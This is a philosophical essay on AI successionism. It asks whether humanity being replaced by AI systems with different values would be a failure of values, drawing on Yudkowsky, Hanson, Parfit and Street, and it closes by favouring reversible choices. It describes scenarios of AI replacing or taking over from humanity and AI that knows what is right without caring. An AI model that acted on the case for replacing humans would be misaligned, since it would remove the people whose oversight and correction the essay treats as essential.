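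Changing a few details changes the verdicts. If people had thought hard about having children and decided against it, they would have acted on their values, and the world of 2350 would look the same. If humans had flourished alongside AI systems that cared only about prime numbers, the outcome could have been excellent even though the most powerful minds on Earth did not share human values. And if people had kept conscious AI systems in misery for two centuries because they sincerely believed that only living flesh matters, they would have acted faithfully on their values, and the fault would have been in the values themselves.

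A critic who calls replacement a betrayal has to claim that people had good values and acted against them. A bad outcome is not enough, and neither are successors with different values, because most people's great-grandchildren will have those. She also can't say that the values were mistaken, since losing them might then be an improvement, which is what a successionist believes. The pacifists who let an invader destroy their community did not act against their values, so their values did not fail in this sense.

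Calling this a failure of values is a little odd. If a surgeon believes in washing her hands but skips it because she is tired, we blame her, not her belief in hygiene. A critic could reply that a value has failed if people don't act on it even when everything is at stake. That is a fair criticism of people who were free to choose differently, but not of a company director who would gladly stop if she could be sure her rivals would stop too.

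### Whose values they are

Calling it a failure also assumes that humans share a single set of values. But a Jain monk who sweeps the path to avoid stepping on insects and a Texan who raises cattle for slaughter disagree about something important, and it isn't obvious that more information would make them agree. If they would still disagree after unlimited reflection, a future could preserve one man's values and violate the other's.

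In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed looking for common ground by having a superintelligence first work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together".

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. It is in box B, so giving him box A would not really help him. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. Without the hatred, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count the murder as part of what Fred wants, in the sense that matters. He adds growing up together because people change one another's minds, and a forecast of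 what someone would think alone in a padded cell would miss this.

The word "coherent" means that the system should act where these improved wishes agree. Yudkowsky thought a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. He also wanted the system to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the system should shut down safely instead of guessing. Later in the essay, he made the rules about agreement optional, partly because they might make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first attempt.

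Rules like these would make replacement harder to approve than a referendum would. Suppose that, on reflection, 60% of people would mildly prefer AI successors and 10% would dread them. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but if we multiply the share of people on each side by how strongly they feel, and the 10% feel eight times as strongly, the opponents win by 80 to 60. Replacement would also need a much clearer majority than the one in this example, because it is something to bring about rather than prevent.

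Nobody can carry out this procedure, and it might not have a single answer. Someone has to write the first definition of what people would want, and Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different results. People might also agree on very little. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, limits it to what most people now alive would want under these conditions. Nearly all of them might agree that nobody should turn them into paperclips, and that would be enough to condemn a paperclip maximiser. They could still disagree about Shiller's gentle replacement.

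Yudkowsky also warns people against using the idea on one another. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky thinks that should settle the matter between humans, because people are bad at predicting each other's considered wishes and too fond of interfering for someone else's good. Enthusiasts who say the public would welcome AI successors if it understood the offer may be right, but by this reasoning they should not act on that prediction while the public says no. The same limit applies to a critic who claims to know that an enthusiast would side with humanity if he thought harder.

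### What past people would have thought of us

Critics tend to assume that something has been lost if our successors' values differ from ours. Robin Hanson thinks our own descendants would fail this test even if nobody built AI. His *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023) starts from three assumptions: human cultures can vary enormously, they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy over the past 100,000 years, and that pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold within the next century or so. He concludes that our descendants will soon have very different values, whether they are made of flesh or metal.

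Hanson raises the possibility that a decade could bring as much cultural change as a thousand years would at today's rate. At that speed, someone who lived to eighty would see 8,000 years' worth of change, which is longer than the time since writing was invented. He also thinks most people in the past would have voted against most of the changes since then if they had understood what was coming. If those changes were progress on the whole, that progress happened partly because people didn't foresee them. He gives nuclear power as a case where people did picture a future vividly, saying that fifty years ago the public imagined a nuclear-powered world and in effect voted against it.

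*What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (Quillette, 2023) attributes people's readiness to treat AI systems as alien partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to a fear of change that ignorance makes worse. But a grandmother who disapproves of her grandchildren's opinions is still alive to say so, while in the AI scenario people fear most, all humans die. One reader of the author's blog post pointed out this difference, which the essay doesn't emphasise.

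The abolition of slavery is a good test of Hanson's argument because nearly everyone now regards that change in values as progress. A Jamaican planter in 1750 who learned that his descendants would abolish slavery might have said that they had lost all respect for property and rank. Abolition was a loss by his values, but we don't think he was right. A departure from earlier values isn't always a loss, so critics of AI successors need a reason to object beyond the departure itself.

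The example is also a problem for Hanson, because what past people would have voted for depends on who gets a vote. Enslaved people outnumbered free people in Jamaica by about nine to one, so if everyone on the island had voted, slavery would probably have ended that year. But that vote wouldn't show that the majority already held modern values. The Maroons, who had escaped slavery and defended their freedom in war, signed treaties in 1739 that required them to return later runaways. It took a change in values for most people to object to slavery itself and not only to their own enslavement.

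Critics can tell this kind of change from mere drift by asking whether people endorse it on reflection. John Newton captained slave ships until 1754 and later wrote against the trade with shame, and he could explain what had changed his mind. In Bostrom's world of digital minds, by contrast, music disappears without anyone changing their mind about it. Hendrycks expects similar drift among AI systems.

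Later people's approval of their own values isn't enough, because people who took a pill that made them love slavery would approve of it too. We also have to ask whether earlier people could have come to agree by learning more and thinking it through, without anyone manipulating them. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain a person's improved wishes to the person she is now. She would accept some wishes as soon as she heard them. Others would seem obvious only after years of education and argument, as was probably true of abolition for many planters. The most distant wouldn't even shock her, because she wouldn't understand them.

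Yudkowsky would let the wishes of our far-off selves block actions but not require them. If there were an 80% chance that they would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, he thinks this would be a good reason to prevent anyone from destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill people's lives with them. This is a sensible way to treat successors whose values we can't understand. We could take their objections to our conduct seriously without agreeing to become like them.

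Hanson might reply that parents don't make their children explain themselves before letting them leave home. In his mind-children essay in Quillette, he imagines someone who wants to keep everyone on Earth because people in space might outnumber those who stayed. He thinks this is a mistake, since both groups would be our descendants. That seems right, but people deciding whom to send could still reasonably refuse to launch a colony of slave traders, even if the traders were their own grandchildren.

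Reflective endorsement is a limited test of progress. Suppose a planter knew everything about the people he owned and reasoned perfectly, but still didn't care about them. He would never approve of abolition. We could say that he was wrong anyway, or only that he was wrong by our standards. Which we can say depends on what makes a value judgement true.

### Values that recommend their own replacement

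Acting on a value can lead people to give it up. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls a theory self-effacing if people who followed it would all try to stop believing it. Critics therefore can't assume that people who gave up human values must have abandoned them first.

Parfit's main example is consequentialism, the view that people should do whatever makes the outcome best. Suppose people who believed this stole too often, because people who want something badly can persuade themselves that taking it would be for the best. There might be less harm if everyone thought stealing was wrong in itself. Consequentialists would then have reason to give up their theory and believe something closer to ordinary morality. Parfit argues that this would not be a defeat for consequentialism, because its aim was a good outcome, whether or not people believed the theory.

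Humanity could be in a similar position. If people cared about knowledge and relieving suffering, and had good evidence that minds with quite different motives would achieve far more of both, building those minds would be a way of acting on human values. This supports the successionist who says that human curiosity and kindness guided people to the end. But this argument works only for values that aim at results. Someone who values keeping her promise to her sister can't satisfy that value by creating a stranger who keeps more promises to other people.

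Even a good reason to change one's values doesn't show that the new values are correct. Parfit imagines himself enslaved by a man who always carries out his threats. He frees himself by coming to believe that it is rational to ignore threats, acting on that belief, and making sure the man knows it. One day the man forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit gives him a coconut. Parfit ignores the threat, and the man carries it out. It made sense for Parfit to change himself, but it was still irrational to die rather than hand over a coconut. People could likewise have good reason to create minds with other values, and those minds could still go badly wrong by following them.

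Parfit also sees a danger in giving up a belief completely. If everyone forgot consequentialism and later conditions made the new morality disastrous, perhaps by raising the risk of nuclear war, nobody would remember that they had adopted it for its effects. They would have no reason to revise it because, as he puts it, "the cord is cut". He suggests that a few people should go on believing the old theory and keep evidence of what happened. If AI systems replaced humanity, this link to the old values might be harder to maintain. AI archivists could preserve the records, but they would also need to care about what was in them. Living humans who still held the old values could notice for themselves that something had gone wrong.

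Some philosophers would reject the idea of a self-effacing morality. John Rawls held that moral principles must be ones that everyone could accept and openly acknowledge to each other. On that view, a morality that worked only if people forgot it could not be right. Parfit leaves the question open because the answer depends on whether people discover morality or make it together.

### If there are moral truths

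Moral realism is the view that people discover what is good or right. Sharon Street defines a realist about value as someone who thinks at least some truths about value hold independently of everyone's attitudes, even the attitudes people would have on reflection. For a realist, the planter who reasoned perfectly and felt nothing was wrong, and all of humanity could be wrong in the same way.

The best case for a successor with different values is that, if there are moral truths, a mind much more intelligent than ours might find some that we have missed, as it might find new theorems. Its values could look monstrous to us because our own are mistaken, just as abolition looked monstrous to slave-owning planters. Replacing human values would then correct an error, so it would not be a failure.

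But a mind could know what is right and not care. A fraudster may understand that fraud is wrong. Even if, as some philosophers think, anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must feel some pull against doing it, a machine could predict which acts were wrong, as it might predict the weather, and feel no pull. Yudkowsky says that at sixteen he made a huge mistake about how morality worked, and so believed he could create a friendly AI just by building a powerful system that improved itself and letting it go. He later concluded that its designers would have to give it a concern for people's wishes, because intelligence alone would not supply one.

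Street's deeper objection, in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), is that realists can't explain how humans would have come to know any moral truths. Like the evolutionary argument against partiality, hers starts from natural selection, but it covers human values in general, including the belief that people should return favours. If we had evolved like lions, males might feel called upon to kill infants fathered by their rivals, and females might not hold it against them.

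A realist has to say how this history relates to the moral truths. One possibility is that there is no relation. Street compares evolution in that case to the wind and tides pushing a boat that is supposed to be going to Bermuda. The boat might get there, but only by luck. Most of our values would probably be wrong, and careful thought couldn't correct them, because people can test a value only against their other values, which evolution also shaped.

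The other possibility is that our ancestors survived partly because they could see moral truths. Street thinks this is poor science, because there is a simpler explanation. A mother who feels that she must protect her baby will leave more descendants whether or not she is right, much as a Venus flytrap benefits from closing on a fly without knowing anything about flies. Since moral truths add nothing to this explanation, Street concludes that we should give up realism and accept that value depends on our attitudes. She presents her argument as conditional on evolutionary claims that she can't prove, though she is fairly confident of their outline.

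Realists have answered Street in several ways. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of her dilemma if a particular claim about value is true and the other if it is false. For example, if pleasure is good, then evolution happened to give us a true belief when it made us enjoy things. If it isn't, then our values are badly wrong, and realists should say so. Skarsaune concludes that Street's argument adds nothing to the doubts realists already had. But this doesn't settle which of the two situations we are in.

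*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a Harvard course handout, sets out another common reply, that the argument would prove too much. Evolution also shaped our sense of what counts as a good reason to believe something. If that makes reasons for action depend on our attitudes, it should do the same to reasons for belief, and it seems crazy to say that the evidence for a round Earth is evidence only because of how we feel about it. A defender of Street would have to find a difference between the two cases, perhaps that evolution favours accurate beliefs about dangers such as tigers. It is less clear that this covers our standards of evidence for things our ancestors never had to deal with.

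Whoever is right, Street's argument weakens the hope for a morally wiser machine. An AI system that learns its values from human writing starts with values shaped by evolution, and competition between AI companies may distort them further. If humans arrived at true values only by luck, such a system would need more luck to do better. If there are no independent moral truths, it has none to discover. A successionist who expects AI to be morally superior therefore needs realism to be true, and needs the machine to have some way to learn the moral truth and a reason to care about it.

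Street's evidence also helps show why people trust strange future humans more than strange AI systems, something Hanson thinks they can't explain. She finds deep patterns in what people have valued across times and cultures, and chimpanzees share some of them. Humans born in 2350 would probably still love their children, although their laws and religions might baffle us. Nobody has comparable evidence about what AI systems would value after redesigning one another for decades.

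### If value depends on us

If Street is right, no standard beyond human attitudes could show humanity to be inferior to its successors. The critics would still have to say whose attitudes set the standard before this could settle the question in their favour.

If everyone's present attitudes determine what is valuable, the planters of 1750 made no mistake by the standard of their day. Most philosophers who think value depends on attitudes avoid this conclusion by appealing to what people would think on reflection. Street describes a view on which a person has a reason to do something if she would still think she did once all her judgements fitted together. On this view, people can be badly wrong about their own reasons, as Fred was about killing Steve. It also still makes sense to call human values mistaken, meaning that they would not survive their holders' scrutiny.

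But this standard may differ from person to person. Under it, as under Williams's theory of reasons, a committed successionist would not be mistaken if she still preferred the machines on reflection. The critics' charge would apply only to people who care about humanity and give it up anyway, like those who wanted children but stayed in with their companions.

People deciding today whether to create successors can reason only from values they already have or could come to hold. The successors might find the future splendid by their own values, but it doesn't follow that we should count their approval in advance. A couple considering whether to raise their son as a bully wouldn't be reassured to learn that he would enjoy it. If they cared about his happiness, it would be because of their own values.

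A realist and a critic of realism can both object to a paperclip maximiser and approve of abolition. They disagree most about successors whose values we can't understand but who claim to know better. A realist has to take that claim seriously, whereas someone who thinks value depends on us can ask whether we would accept it if we understood it. In practice, both would want the successors to explain themselves and would want time to consider the explanation.

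### Steps nobody can undo

Philosophers have argued about realism for more than two thousand years, so people will probably have to decide about AI before anyone settles the question. While it remains open, choices that leave room for correction are more reasonable than those that don't.

Suppose that, compared with carrying on as we are, replacing humanity would be worth 100 if it were the right decision and minus 100 if it were wrong. Waiting a century would lose 5 but reveal the answer, so people could then go ahead only if it was right. With these invented figures, they should go ahead immediately only if they are more than 95% sure. If they could undo a wrong decision for a total loss of 10, they would need to be only a little more than 50% sure. The stakes are the same in both cases, but the irreversible step needs much more support because waiting can prevent a mistake that nobody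 could correct afterwards.

The comparison depends on people learning something during the century. If they only repeated the same arguments, they would have given up 5 and gained nothing. Progress seems possible on some of the relevant questions, such as which machines are conscious and whether a given AI system is honest. It may not be possible on others, and waiting until every philosopher agreed would be unreasonable.

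Some forms of handover and merger can be reversed, at least early on. Full replacement leaves no humans to change their minds, although their successors might. Yudkowsky wanted the starting rules of his proposal to contain no steps that couldn't be undone, and he complained that people who wrote lists of moral principles for AI never asked what would happen if the list was wrong.

Defenders of AI successors can reply that forbidding them forever would also be irreversible, and might make a serious moral mistake permanent. Permanent control by slave-owning planters could have preserved slavery, just as a machine ruler built in 1700 could have. Yudkowsky suspects that we too would look like barbarians to people a few years ahead, and suggests that the wrongs we don't yet recognize may include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. Hanson fears that if the public could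 see the future clearly, it would vote to stop each big change until progress stopped.

This is a good argument against fixing present values, but human control doesn't have to fix them. People's values have changed throughout history while people were in charge, partly because the old die and the young disagree with them. That could stop if people used AI to enforce today's laws forever, or if the same politicians lived for a thousand years. Both risks are reasons to limit what one generation can impose on the next, but they don't justify hurrying to replace humanity.

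A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* thinks people should try to understand how values drift before they allow much of it. The commenter accepts that people might never make progress, and so stifle the future permanently, but thinks the attempt is worth more than the next ten years out of a billion. This seems right about the scale of the choice. But a temporary ban can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, because inspectors want to keep their jobs and politicians rarely like reopening old treaties. A ban with an expiry date would be safer, since each generation would have to argue for it again.

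Even with such a date, people might wait too long, and some good lives that AI systems could have had would begin late or never begin. But people who had waited a century too long could still go ahead the following year, whereas if they replaced themselves too early, no human would be left to reconsider, and the successors might not see anything wrong.
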